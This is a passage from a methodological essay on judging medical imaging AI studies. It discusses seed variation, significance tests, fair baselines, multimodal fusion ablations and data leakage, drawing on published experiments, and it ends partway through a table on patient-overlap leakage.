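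Suppose A wins 22 of the 29 pairs, a share of 0.76. A bootstrap that resamples the pairs gives a 95% interval from about 0.59 to 0.90. A passes if the lower end is above 0.5, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, and the upper end is above 0.75, which means the advantage could be large enough to matter. A meets both conditions here. The rule is looser than "at least 0.75" suggests, because only the upper end has to exceed 0.75. A would also pass with 20 wins, a share of 0.69, but not with 19, because the interval would then extend below 0.5.

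In the simulations, this test gave false positives about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of real improvements. If both methods' scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, the probability threshold of 0.75 corresponds to a true gap of about 0.0095 in score.

### Retraining published medical models

None of those five tasks involved medical scans. In *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2023), Bosma, Peeters and colleagues retrained published algorithms that detect prostate cancer on MRI, detect pancreatic cancer on CT and estimate whether a lung nodule is malignant, along with two that outline organs. Each algorithm was an ensemble that combined the predictions of 5 or 20 networks. They retrained each ensemble seven or ten times on the same data.

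The AUROCs of the best and worst runs differed by 0.023 for the diagnosis of prostate cancer, 0.038 for pancreatic cancer and 0.017 for lung nodules. The standard deviations across runs were 0.008, 0.012 and 0.005, and those of the individual networks were larger, up to 0.024. Results for outlining the pancreas were much more stable, with a range of only 0.002 in Dice score.

Bosma and colleagues then ran a paired bootstrap between runs of the same algorithm. Because the training method was the same, a test that compares methods correctly should give a p-value below 0.05 in about 5% of these comparisons. The bootstrap did so in 26 of 174 (15%), and in three of them the p-value was below 0.001. They give an interval of 9.6% to 20.2% for this rate, but their formula assumes independent comparisons. The 174 comparisons reuse only 24 runs, so the true interval is wider. Comparing the individual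 networks gave a similar rate of 16%.

The bootstrap resamples patients while holding each trained model fixed. This is a valid way to test whether one trained model is better than another, and some runs probably were better than others. But it cannot show whether the method is better.

Bosma and colleagues recommend a permutation test on the scores of repeated runs. Suppose three runs of method A score 0.92, 0.91 and 0.91, and three runs of method B score 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89. If the methods were equally good, any three of the six scores would be equally likely to belong to A. There are 20 ways to choose three scores from six, and only the actual one gives A a lead this large, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. With more runs, a program shuffles the A and B labels a few thousand times instead of listing every possibility.

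With three runs per method, the lowest possible p-value is 0.05, however large the gap. With one run per method, there are only two ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't fall below 0.5. Bosma and colleagues checked the test by simulation because retraining real networks enough times would have been impractical. They simulated 30,000 comparisons between equally good methods with ten runs each, and 4.7% had a p-value below 0.05.

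A permutation test on one shared test set accounts for chance variation in training but not in which patients were sampled, whereas the bootstrap does the reverse. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) formalizes this distinction by splitting the variance of a run's AUROC into a part from the seed and a part from the test sample. The spread across runs contains both parts when each run has its own test sample, but if all runs share a test set, the conclusion applies only to that set. Bouthillier and colleagues advise using a new split for each pair of runs, which covers both parts within the limits of one dataset.

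Competition rankings have the same weakness as a table of single runs. In PI-CAI, a competition for detecting prostate cancer on MRI, the five best scores were 0.757, 0.752, 0.752, 0.742 and 0.740. Bosma and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.013 for this score across their own runs. When they simulated retraining every entry with that much variation, the winner came first again only 38% of the time, compared with the 20% expected for each of five equally good entries.

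Åkesson, Töger and Heiberg (2024), in *Random effects during training*, did the same kind of experiment with more runs. They trained nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation program, to outline brain tumours, the hippocampus and the heart, using 50 seeds for each task. On a held-out test set, the best seed was significantly better than 0% to 76% of the other 49, depending on the task. In five-fold cross-validation, the range was 10% to 38%.

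Part of this comes from picking the best of 50 models. If all 50 were equally good on new patients and the test worked as intended, the top scorer would still significantly beat about 30% of the others, because its score benefited most from chance. The cross-validation figures are close to that 30%, but the 76% is far above it, so some seeds probably did produce better models on at least one task. Either way, a team that compares its best seed with one run of a rival method can find a significant difference even when neither method is better.

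### How much seed variation adds

Suppose the scores of methods A and B each have a standard deviation of 0.01 across seeds, and the test set is so large that the choice of patients no longer matters. One run of each gives A 0.91 and B 0.90. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.01, or 0.014, so the gap is 0.71 standard deviations. Under a flat prior, the chance that B is the better method is 0.24, and adding test patients would not reduce it.

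Averaging more runs of each method gives a more reliable ranking. With ten runs per method, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 0.01 × √(2/10), or 0.0045. If the gap is still 0.01, the chance of a reversed order drops to about 0.013. Six runs of each method are enough to bring that chance below 0.05.

Sanchez and colleagues accounted for variation between training runs by adding both models' squared seed standard deviations to the squared standard error in the false-claim calculation. They used a standard deviation of 0.01 for each model, roughly the middle of published values that ranged from 0.002 to 0.024, most of them from Bosma and colleagues. With this change, single-run gaps of about one point remained unreliable at any test set size, and gaps generally had to exceed three points to identify the better model reliably. For classification test sets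 with fewer than 300 patients, even a six-point gap left a false-claim probability above 5%.

The calculation assumes that seed variation stays at 0.01 as the test set grows, but there is good evidence that it shrinks. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and divided the test images into two halves. The quarter of the runs that scored best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points across runs, but Jordan estimated that it would be just 0.03 on unlimited new images. Different runs get different hard images right, and a lucky run gets more of the hard images in the test set right.

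For tasks with two classes, Jordan derived a formula for this luck. If all runs are equally good on new cases, the variance of their test accuracy is about the error rate divided by twice the number of test patients. With 500 test patients and an error rate of 0.10, the standard deviation is √(0.10/1,000), or 0.01. Sanchez and colleagues used this value, which can therefore arise without any real difference between runs. A paired test already allows for this luck because it counts the patients on whom the two models disagree, so adding it again counts it twice. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates come from datasets of a few hundred cases and may be too pessimistic for large test sets.

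Jordan found two situations in which the seed does change how good the model is. One is unstable training. When Jordan fine-tuned a large language model 1,000 times on a small task, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, or 2.08 after removing chance variation from the test set. The other is a test set that differs from the training data, where the real variance between runs was at least six times larger.

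That second exception fits the results of Bosma and colleagues, who tested all three diagnostic algorithms on scans from hospitals that had not supplied the training data, and it would explain why the paired bootstrap produced three times as many false positives as it should have. If training is stable, the paired test may already cover most of the variation in a comparison within one hospital. But Jordan's networks were trained on 50,000 images, and it is unclear how well the finding applies to networks trained on a few hundred scans.

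### Measurements from 2026

Recent studies on large medical datasets mostly find that average scores change little when a model is retrained with a different random seed. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, trained three networks with three seeds each on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and tested them on 25,596 images. The standard deviations of the mean AUROC over 14 findings were 0.0009, 0.0025 and 0.0031 for the three networks. For hernia, a rare finding, the standard deviation reached 0.03. In *GLINT* (2026), which also uses three seeds, the standard deviations were mostly 0.001 to 0.002 for classifying chest X-rays, but 0.049 for one segmentation task.

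Differences between methods on large datasets are often small too. In Qiu's experiments, the networks ConvNeXt-Tiny and DenseNet-121 averaged 0.8025 and 0.7983. If those averages and their spreads across seeds are right, comparing one run of each would put DenseNet-121 ahead about one time in ten. Qiu also repeated an older study that had compared five augmentation recipes with one run each. Given the seed variation Qiu measured, the differences among that study's top three recipes could not be told apart from zero.

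*Cracks in Embeddings*, a 2026 study, shows how a lucky seed can make two models look equal. It adapted several pretrained chest X-ray models to a diagnostic task with seed 42, then repeated this with three other seeds, using the same 3,000 test images. CheXWorld and RadJEPA tied at 0.616 with seed 42. In the repeats, RadJEPA's score hardly changed, while CheXWorld averaged 0.579 with a standard deviation of 0.014.

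Repeating the training can also strengthen a claim. *Medical Image Segmentation based on Deep Active Contour and Mean Curvature Loss* compares two loss functions, the formulas for the error that training reduces. In the 2026 experiment on MRI scans of the spleen, the new loss had a Dice score of 0.835 against 0.830 with seed 42. Over five seeds, its average lead grew to 0.016, and its scores varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.008 against 0.023. The new loss won with four of the five seeds. If each loss were equally likely to win, the new one would still win at least four times out of five 19% of the time, so five seeds don't settle which loss is better.

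Some teams now set a threshold based on seed variation. *Nanopath* (2026), a project that trains models on microscope images of tissue, measured a standard deviation of 0.0017 across seeds and counts an improvement as reliable only if it exceeds 0.004. That is about 1.7 standard deviations of the difference between two single runs, close to the usual 5% limit. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026), a study of photographs of the back of the eye, required in advance that a new way of combining three networks beat an equal vote by more than the seed noise on average and win with all three seeds. It reported that both proposed methods scored slightly below the equal vote and so did not meet the rule.

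Other papers report results from a single training run but state the limitation. *UniPro* (2026) compares segmentation models using one training run per method and explains that its significance tests describe only variation between test cases. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) labels results from one seed as "single-seed signal" and separates them from results based on several seeds.

### Judging a model and judging a method

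Bosma and colleagues point out that when a team develops an algorithm for clinical use, the performance of that trained algorithm matters, not the stability of the training method. Bouthillier and colleagues likewise exclude fixed models from their framework, because only the choice of test data is still left to chance. But if a vendor retrains a model that a hospital has installed, the new version may perform differently, so the hospital needs a new test.

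The seed also matters for a fixed model because average scores can hide large changes in individual patients' predicted risks. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained a small neural network 100 times on the same 500 simulated patients, changing only the seed. Its accuracy stayed at about 73.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. But for a typical patient with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, the middle 95% of the predicted risks spanned about 0.14, so one run might put the risk at 0.38 and another at 0.52. Logistic regression, fitted with a procedure with no randomness, gave each patient the same predicted risk every time.

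Miller and Blume call this seed effect comparable to the effect of drawing new training patients, but in their figures for 500 patients it is smaller, since new training patients widened the network's range to 0.49. The practical effect also depends on the decision threshold. In data from a large heart attack trial, predictions varied most for high-risk patients, who were far above the 7% threshold for action, so the variation often would not have changed the decision. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, a 2025 study of medical AI more broadly, also found that small changes in training altered predictions for individual patients while overall performance stayed statistically the same.

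The main objection to repeated training is the computing time it takes. Bosma and colleagues used about 4,000 hours of graphics card time, and one five-network ensemble took about 180 hours. Comparing two such methods with ten runs each would take 3,600 hours, and they question whether the extra rigour always justifies the environmental impact. The same comparison would take 400 hours for their lung nodule algorithm, which needs about 20 hours per ensemble.

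Repeating the training would have taken relatively little computing in the thyroid study in Chongqing. Zhou and colleagues had already done 180 training runs, and repeating only the hybrid and the plain Transformer with five new seeds and new folds would have added 200. The repeats would probably have shown no clear winner for second-echelon nodes, where the two networks were 0.001 apart. For non-sentinel nodes, where the hybrid led by 0.038, they could have given claim 3 real support.

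## Is the multimodal model compared with fair rivals?

A model's lead can hold up on new patients and over repeated training runs and still have little to do with its new design. The model may have had more careful tuning than its baselines, or an input they lacked. Claim 3, that the training method is better, would then be wrong about the cause of the lead, and another team that adopted the design would not get the gain.

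### Equal effort for every model

Teams usually try several combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and keep the one that scores best on the validation patients. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the true accuracy of each varies across settings with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the validation data reliably identify the best combination, the best of 50 is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five is 1.16 above it. A team that tries 50 combinations for its own model and five for the baseline therefore gives its model an average lead of about 0.011, roughly the median gap that Christodoulou and colleagues found between the top two methods in conference papers. A larger test set or new seeds would not expose the problem, because the better-tuned model really is more accurate.

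Giving every network the same settings, as the thyroid study did, does not make the comparison fair. In the study of pneumonia on children's X-rays, changing the training policy affected the AUROC more than changing the architecture did.

A fairer protocol gives every model the same search for training settings. Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout (2026), in *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data*, did this for networks that predict death in hospital. For the ordinary networks, they tried 50 combinations of learning rate, training length and a penalty on large weights, each with five random seeds, for a total of 250 training runs. They then retrained the combination with the best average validation AUROC using five new seeds, and only then used the test patients.

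Pretraining can also make a comparison unfair. A pretrained network has first been trained on another, usually larger, dataset, so it starts the real task with useful weights instead of random ones. In *nnU-Net Revisited*, Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024) describe papers that pretrained the new model but trained the baselines from scratch, and others that gave the new model extra training data or a much larger computing budget.

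Some teams copy the baseline's score from the paper that introduced it instead of retraining the baseline. The copied score often comes from other patients or another split of the same ones, and a paired test is impossible without the baseline's answer for each patient. Public leaderboards use the same test set for every entry, but Isensee and colleagues point out that some entries average the predictions of 20 trained networks while others do not. Averaging usually raises the score regardless of the model's design.

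### Retesting the successors of nnU-Net

Isensee and colleagues measured how much these problems matter in 3D segmentation, the outlining of organs and tumours on CT and MRI scans. The standard network for this task is the U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks a scan in steps to take in wider context, then enlarges it again to draw a precise outline. In 2018, members of the same group released nnU-Net, a program that leaves the U-Net almost unchanged and configures it automatically for each dataset, for example by choosing how much of the scan to process at once. Many later papers replaced parts of the U-Net with attention or with Mamba, a newer layer for long sequences, and reported better scores.

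The researchers ran 19 configurations of old and new methods on six public datasets, using the same five-fold splits and the same graphics card with 40 GB of memory. If a method could configure itself, they let it. Otherwise they used its published settings for the most similar dataset and lowered the learning rate if training failed to converge. They measured how well each dataset separates methods by dividing the spread of scores between methods by the spread of one method's scores across the five folds. The ratio was below 1 for BTCV, a set of only 30 abdominal scans, so the noise was larger than the differences between methods. On BraTS, a large set of brain tumour scans, nearly every method scored about the same. Several papers that claimed superiority had taken at least half of their evidence from one of these two datasets.

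These are some of the average Dice scores, multiplied by 100, on the three datasets that separated methods best:

| Method | Kidney tumours | Abdominal organs | Heart | Graphics card hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net, original | 86.04 | 88.64 | 91.54 | 9 |
| nnU-Net, largest new version | 88.67 | 89.68 | 91.48 | 66 |
| MedNeXt (convolutional) | 88.25 | 89.62 | 92.65 | 68 |
| CoTr (attention and convolution) | 84.59 | 88.02 | 90.56 | 18 |
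| SwinUNETR V2 (attention) | 84.14 | 86.24 | 92.01 | 15 |
| nnFormer (attention) | 75.85 | 81.55 | 92.40 | 8 |
| U-Mamba | 86.22 | 89.13 | 91.79 | 24 |
| U-Mamba without Mamba layers | 85.98 | 89.04 | 91.89 | 24 |

None of the attention-based networks matched the original nnU-Net on kidney tumours or abdominal organs, but two beat it on the heart scans. The paper's general statement that they fail to match it is therefore slightly too strong.

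The last two rows are the most instructive. The paper that introduced U-Mamba compared it with an nnU-Net that lacked residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer and make training easier. U-Mamba had both these shortcuts and the Mamba layers. Isensee and colleagues switched off the Mamba layers and kept everything else. Over all six datasets, U-Mamba averaged 87.05 with the Mamba layers and 87.07 without them, against 86.77 for the original nnU-Net. The Mamba layers therefore did not cause U-Mamba's small gain over the original nnU-Net.

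Configuration mattered more than architecture. SwinUNETR, an attention-based network, scored 81.27 on kidney tumours inside nnU-Net and 52.82 inside Auto3DSeg, a rival program that also configures networks automatically. That 28-point gap is more than twice the gap between the best and worst architectures run inside nnU-Net. Auto3DSeg did score higher on abdominal organs, with 85.05 against 83.81. Network size also affected the results. When the researchers enlarged one of their own new versions of nnU-Net without changing the design, its kidney score rose from 86.79 to 88.67 and its training time from 12 hours to 66. A paper that compares a large new network with the small original could attribute this gain to a better architecture.

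Some gains remained. MedNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, scored best on five of the six datasets. But it needed at least seven times as much training as the original nnU-Net, and further experiments showed that part of its lead came from the image resolution it works at.

The team has a stake in nnU-Net and ran most of the rivals inside its own program, which could have favoured networks that resemble a U-Net. But the best of the three networks in Auto3DSeg was also convolutional. A more important limit is that nearly all the networks were trained from random weights on at most 1,251 scans, and the researchers think attention-based networks could do better with more data and better pretraining. The results date from 2024, so they do not cover later designs.

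### Simple baselines

Whenever the inputs include ordinary clinical values, the rivals should include logistic regression and boosted trees. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of earlier ones. Both models train in minutes and have few settings to tune. If a network cannot beat them, its extra complexity has not improved performance on that dataset.

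An old statistical method can also outperform a new network on richer data. Hu, Tripodi and colleagues (2026), in *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness*, used tissue images and gene activity from 3,747 breast cancer cases and 3,887 lung cancer cases for eight prediction tasks. They compressed each patient's thousands of gene readings in three ways: with UCE, a large network pretrained on cell data; with scVI, a smaller network fitted to their own training patients; and with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which patients differ most. A small network then made the prediction. PCA gave the highest AUROC on five of the eight tasks, ahead of the other gene methods and all four image networks. For breast cancer subtype, it reached 0.896, compared with 0.865 for scVI and 0.756 for UCE.

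The comparison with UCE was not quite fair, as Hu and colleagues recognise. They used the pretrained UCE without further training, but fitted PCA and scVI to data from the training patients. UCE might do much better if it were also trained on those patients. Until somebody tries that, PCA is the baseline to beat on this data.

### Separating the data from the design

A multimodal model is often compared with models that get fewer inputs. Suppose a network that combines an X-ray with laboratory values has an AUROC of 0.85, and a convolutional network that uses the X-ray alone has 0.78. The gap shows that the laboratory values contain information the image network lacked, but not that the new way of combining them with the X-ray is effective, because a logistic regression on the laboratory values alone might have reached 0.84.

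Separating the value of the data from the value of the design takes a small grid of models, all tested on the same patients:

| Model | What its score is for |
|---|---|
| Each input alone | The best of these is the score that any combination has to beat |
| A simple model on all inputs | A network that cannot beat it is unnecessary |
| All inputs joined simply | Its lead over the best single input is the value of combining the data |
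| All inputs with the new fusion design | Its lead over simple joining is the value of the design |

The simple way to join the inputs is usually concatenation, in which a network turns each input into a list of numbers and a small classifier receives the lists end to end. The simple model on all inputs can be a regression that takes the clinical values and a few numbers from the image, such as the tumour's size or an image network's predicted probability.

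The single-input models should be tuned as carefully as the combined model and tested on the same patients. If the image model is tested on everyone and the combined model only on patients with complete records, the two scores describe different kinds of patients, because doctors do not order medical tests at random.

The thyroid table includes a regression on clinical data but no network that uses the films alone. It therefore suggests that the films add a lot to the clinical data, but it cannot show what the clinical data add to the films.

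### A nearly complete grid for lung cancer

Kim and Hwang (2026) come close to filling the grid in *CRUX*. They predicted survival after lung cancer surgery for 2,157 patients at five South Korean hospitals, training on four and testing on the fifth, which had 446 patients. The inputs were a CT scan, microscope slides of the tumour, and four clinical variables: age, sex, smoking history and tumour location. Their new model, CRUX, converts the clinical variables into a short paragraph, encodes it with a biomedical language model, and uses the result as a hub through which the CT and slide features exchange information.

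The score is the concordance index, which is similar to the AUROC but used for survival times. It is the share of comparable patient pairs in which the model predicted a higher risk for the one who died first.

| Inputs and model | Cross-validation at four hospitals | Held-out hospital |
|---|---|---|
| CT alone | 0.607 | 0.584 |
| Slides alone | 0.777 | 0.616 |
| Four clinical variables, boosted trees | 0.622 | 0.689 |
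| Four clinical variables, encoded as text | 0.714 | 0.732 |
| All three inputs, concatenated | 0.792 | 0.749 |
| All three inputs, CRUX | 0.819 | 0.761 |
| Nine clinical variables, Cox regression | 0.767 | 0.768 |
| Nine clinical variables, boosted trees | 0.743 | 0.772 |

At the held-out hospital, adding both kinds of image to the clinical text by simple concatenation raised the concordance index by 0.017, and the new design raised it by another 0.012. Only about 58 patients died there. If the concordance index behaves like an AUROC, the standard error of a single score is close to 0.04, so either gain could be due to chance, although a paired test would be more sensitive.

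The last two rows change the comparison. Cox regression, the standard regression for survival times, used nine variables. These were the original four plus five that doctors already use for prognosis, of which four describe the cancer's stage and one its subtype. Without images or a neural network, it scored slightly higher than CRUX at the held-out hospital, though well below it in cross-validation.

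Kim and Hwang deliberately left stage and subtype out of CRUX because experts work out both from the images, so including them would give the model a human reading of the same scans and slides. That is a sound choice for a study of whether a network can extract prognostic information by itself. It is less helpful for claim 5, about better care, because by the time a hospital has slides from the operation, its pathologists will generally have recorded the stage and subtype too. A surgeon would want to know whether CRUX adds any information beyond stage and subtype.

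The study only partly answers this question. When the researchers added stage and subtype to the clinical paragraph, the text-only network barely improved, from 0.732 to 0.734, although the Cox regression scored 0.768 on the same nine variables. Turning the stage into text apparently lost most of its value. Two smaller fusion networks improved by 0.007 and 0.003. The study lacks a Cox regression on the nine variables plus the CRUX risk score. Comparing that model with the Cox regression on the nine variables alone would show what the images add.

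Of the models that used only the four basic variables, the one that encoded them as text did best at the held-out hospital, scoring 0.732. Boosted trees scored 0.689, and a small neural network on the raw values scored 0.638, which was lower than the 0.657 from ranking patients by age alone. A paper that used that small network as its only clinical baseline would have made its fusion model look much better than it was.

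### When the text already contains the answer

Inputs are most unequal in studies that pair X-rays with their written reports. In *Guided Co-Attention with Adaptive Gating for Multimodal Medical Data Fusion*, Raju, Siddappa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, using 2,129 X-rays and the findings section of each report. They ran every model with three seeds and tested on 211 cases. The image-only network was right 70.46% of the time, the text-only network 95.26%, and the new fusion model 96.05%.

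Against the image network, fusion appears to gain almost 26 points. Against the text network it gains 0.79 points, which comes to five more correct answers out of 633 over the three runs. The fusion model's accuracy varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.99 points, so its lead is smaller than its own variation. (The paper gives the text model a standard deviation of 0.07 points, which is too small to be right, since a single case is worth 0.47.)

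Raju and colleagues write that higher averages on all five metrics suggest that the image adds something the report lacks. But the five metrics are calculated from the same predictions, so their agreement adds less support than it seems.

A radiologist writes the report after looking at the image that the model is trying to classify, and the findings section may state outright that the lungs are clear. The label comes from medical index terms attached to the same record, so the text model mostly has to recover an indexer's summary from the description. Age and blood test results, by contrast, exist before anybody reads the scan. A fusion model that needs the report also cannot help the radiologist read the scan, because the report doesn't exist yet. Raju and colleagues make the same point about the text and suggest testing the design on less diagnostic descriptions.

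The simplest model in the grid with both inputs already uses cross-attention, in which each element of one input draws on the relevant elements of the other, so we can't tell how well plain concatenation would do. The table also includes CheXFuse, the same team's earlier fusion model, at 95.73%, but leaves two of its five scores blank. The blanks suggest that the team took CheXFuse's scores from the earlier paper. If so, the gap of 0.32 points may not reflect the design at all.

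### Hospital records with chest X-rays

The case for fusion is stronger when the inputs are separate measurements. MedFuse, an existing design, passes a patient's vital signs and laboratory results through an LSTM and the chest X-ray through a convolutional network, then concatenates the outputs. Lechuga López and colleagues used it to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours in intensive care. They had 6,215 stays with both inputs, 1,242 of them for testing, and trained each final model with five random seeds. The average AUROC was 0.615 with the X-ray alone, 0.760 with the records alone and 0.819 with both. The standard errors across seeds were 0.007 or less, so variation between seeds cannot explain the gain of 0.059 over the records alone.

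But the size of that gain depends on how well the records model was trained. The same paper introduces a training method that shows the network deliberately corrupted inputs and rewards it for being unsure about them. With this method, the network reached 0.825 from the records alone, more than MedFuse reached with both inputs. Adding the X-ray raised that to 0.835, a gain of 0.010, compared with 0.059 under ordinary training on the same data.

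The new method got more tuning, since its networks started from the best ordinary ones and went through another 250 runs. The extra tuning is probably not the main reason for its success, because a similar network that went through the same procedure without the corrupted inputs scored only 0.820 with both inputs. More likely, the ordinary records network was a weak baseline that left information unused, and the X-ray made up for some of it.

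The clearest success for fusion comes from a different task on the same data source. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, trained models to recognise 25 conditions, such as kidney failure, in intensive care patients. The average AUROC over five seeds was 0.681 for the records alone, 0.654 for the X-ray alone and 0.739 for MedFuse, which combines them. The two inputs are about equally informative, so each has more room to add information the other lacks.

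That study also tested two more elaborate ways of combining the inputs. DrFuse, which trains the networks to align what they learn from the two inputs, scored 0.726, and MeTra, which joins them with a transformer, scored 0.707. Both scored higher than the records alone but lower than MedFuse's concatenation. A paper that compared either design only with single-input models could have reported a gain of 0.045 or 0.026 and wrongly attributed it to the architecture instead of the added data.

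Fusion did not reliably improve calibration. The model that used only the records had the smallest average calibration error, and MedFuse was significantly better calibrated than both single-input models for only one of the 25 conditions. A team that plans to use a decision threshold would need to check calibration separately.

### When a second input makes the model worse

More inputs also mean more weights to fit, and a network can learn chance patterns from an uninformative input. In the cancer benchmark by Hu and colleagues, three fusion designs combined tissue images with gene data. Late fusion gave the highest AUROC for detecting a sign of faulty DNA repair in breast cancer, but on other tasks fusion helped little or not at all. In predicting whether a lung tumour carried many mutations, gene data alone gave the best accuracy, 0.697, and two of the three fusion designs fell well below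 it. The researchers conclude that fusion helps when both inputs contribute and can hurt when one dominates. They used a single seed and 300 test cases per cancer, so the standard error of the 0.697 accuracy is about 0.026, and some of the smaller reversals may be due to chance.

Repeated splits give firmer evidence. In *CAtCh*, Colonel, Hagler and colleagues (2025) tested whether software can detect cognitive impairment from a recording, about a minute long, of a person describing a drawing of a kitchen. They randomly divided 157 people, 28 of them impaired, into training and test sets 100 times. Several published methods combine what a person says with how it sounds, so the researchers removed each input in turn.

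The results differed by method:

- A method that joins measures of word choice and grammar with measures of the timing and pitch of speech did significantly worse than its own sound half, on both metrics.
- A memory fusion network, built from recurrent networks, came out slightly ahead of either half, but the difference was nowhere near significant.
- A method that combines features from pretrained speech and language networks clearly beat its language half. It did not significantly beat its best sound-only version.

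According to the paper's abstract, multimodal methods outperformed unimodal ones. This claim rests mainly on comparisons of whole methods from different teams, which differ in much more than their inputs. Removing one half of a method at a time is the better test, and in that test combining inputs gave no significant gain over the best single input. The 100 test sets contain about seven impaired people each and reuse the same 157 people, so they are not independent and the p-values are probably too small.

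### Does the fusion design matter?

A new fusion design needs to beat simple joining, and how hard that is varies by dataset. *MULTIBENCH++* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 ways of combining inputs on 37 datasets, nine of them medical. Unlike most comparison tables, it treated every design equally. An automated search chose the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and the training algorithm for each one, and the researchers ran them all with three seeds.

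Concatenation did about as well as the best design on some of the medical datasets and clearly worse on others. On a breast cancer dataset with 875 patients, it scored 78.17, against 78.77 for the best design. On a dataset of 306 tumours with three kinds of molecular data, it scored 51.91, against 62.84 for the best design. The best design also varied by dataset. On data from 351 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease, it was an older design that multiplies the features of the inputs with one another, which scored 75.71, against 70.95 for concatenation.

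We can learn little about fusion from some of the ties. In one intensive care dataset for predicting death, eight of the 11 designs had exactly the same accuracy, 90.05%, most likely because they all predicted survival for nearly everyone. The paper's main results also include no single-input models, so we can use them to compare designs but not to judge whether a second input was worth adding.

### What an ablation shows

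An ablation removes one part or one input of a model and retrains the rest. The U-Mamba experiment was a useful one because it changed one thing, kept the computing budget the same and covered six datasets. Ablations that support a new design are harder to interpret, especially when a team trains each version only once.

Suppose a team has a working model and tries eight additions, none of which affects performance. It trains each version once and keeps an addition only if the score beats the best so far. The nine scores differ only by chance, so the team will keep about two of the additions on average. The table will show the score rising with every part, because the team dropped the parts that didn't raise it. With a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, the final model will appear about 0.015 better than it is.

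A steady rise in an ablation table is weak evidence that each component helps. Raju and colleagues report a "progressive contribution" from their components, and they did use three seeds. Their model with cross-attention in both directions had an average accuracy of 95.58%. Adding a gate that weighs the two directions for each patient raised it to 95.73%, and adding a mechanism that weighs individual words and image regions raised it to 96.05%. Across the three runs combined, these gains amount to one more correct answer out of 633, then two more. The gate had a larger effect at a strict threshold, where the share of abnormal cases the model caught rose from 83% to 93%. But a simpler version with only one direction had already caught 95%, so the gate mostly recovered what averaging the two directions had lost.

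More runs and larger effects make an ablation more persuasive. Lechuga López and colleagues removed the parts of their training method one at a time and used five seeds. With neither part, the AUROC was 0.820. Corrupted inputs alone raised it to 0.832. The other part, a set of patients whose X-rays and records seemed to disagree, raised it only to 0.821 alone. Both together gave 0.835. The corrupted inputs clearly account for most of the gain on these test patients. The further 0.003 from adding the patient set is about twice its standard error across seeds, which does not account for the chance selection of these 1,242 test patients.

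Even a well-repeated ablation measures only what a part contributes to one particular model. The X-ray's contribution fell from 0.059 to 0.010 when the training method changed. Two inputs that carry the same information can both look useless, because the model can still use one when the other is removed. Teams also usually tune the full model and then retrain the reduced versions with the same settings, which puts the reduced versions at a disadvantage. Tuning each version separately takes more work, but without it the comparison still has the unequal effort that the ablation was supposed to rule out.

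Kim and Hwang report their comparisons of hub designs on the held-out hospital, where CRUX scored 0.761 and the alternatives scored between 0.680 and 0.732. If those scores influenced the choice of design, the hospital was no longer fully held out, and 0.761 is somewhat too high.

A single run per version is enough when the effect is very large. Removing the records from MedFuse lowered its AUROC for death in hospital from 0.819 to 0.615, a drop many times larger than the variation between seeds. The gate in the X-ray model had a much smaller effect, a gain of one correct answer in 633. Even if the versions with and without the gate disagreed on only 2% of patients, it would take more than 20,000 test patients to distinguish that gain from chance.

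## Does the score reflect the disease or the way the dataset was made?

Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, so that 90% of its pneumonia images and 20% of its other images come from that machine. A network that recognised only the machine would have an AUROC of 0.85. If researchers hold out a random fifth of the images for testing, those images will have about the same proportions, and the network will score about 0.85 on them too. Using ten times as many test images, new random seeds or better-tuned competing models would not expose the problem, because none of these changes the link between machine and diagnosis. If the hospital began using the portable machine for everyone, the score would fall to 0.5.

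The machine in this example is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label because of how the dataset was made and not because of the disease. Data leakage is a different fault, in which the model receives information in training that it would not have in use. Leakage undermines claim 2, about new patients from the same source, because the test patients are not really new to the model. A shortcut can leave claim 2 true for as long as the hospital keeps the same practices, but still make claim 4, about other hospitals, false. It can also make claim 5, about better care, false, because a doctor who ordered the portable X-ray learns nothing from a model that detects it.

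### The same patient in training and test

Many datasets contain several images per patient. If researchers divide the images at random, images of the same patient end up in both the training and test sets, and the network can score well by matching test images to patients in the training set.

Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured the effect on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients with one of three types of tumour. They trained four convolutional networks with five-fold cross-validation, first keeping each patient's slices in one fold and then dividing the slices at random, with the same number of slices and the same mix of tumours in each fold. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, the leukemia study, made the same comparison on 10,661 images of single blood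 cells from 73 people. It used two classifiers, boosted trees and a support vector machine, which worked on features from a frozen pretrained network. The brain scores are balanced accuracies, the average share of each class that the model gets right, and the leukemia scores are AUROCs:

| Model | Patients kept apart | Images divided at random | Difference (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours, ResNet50 | 0.939 | 0.982 | 0.043 |
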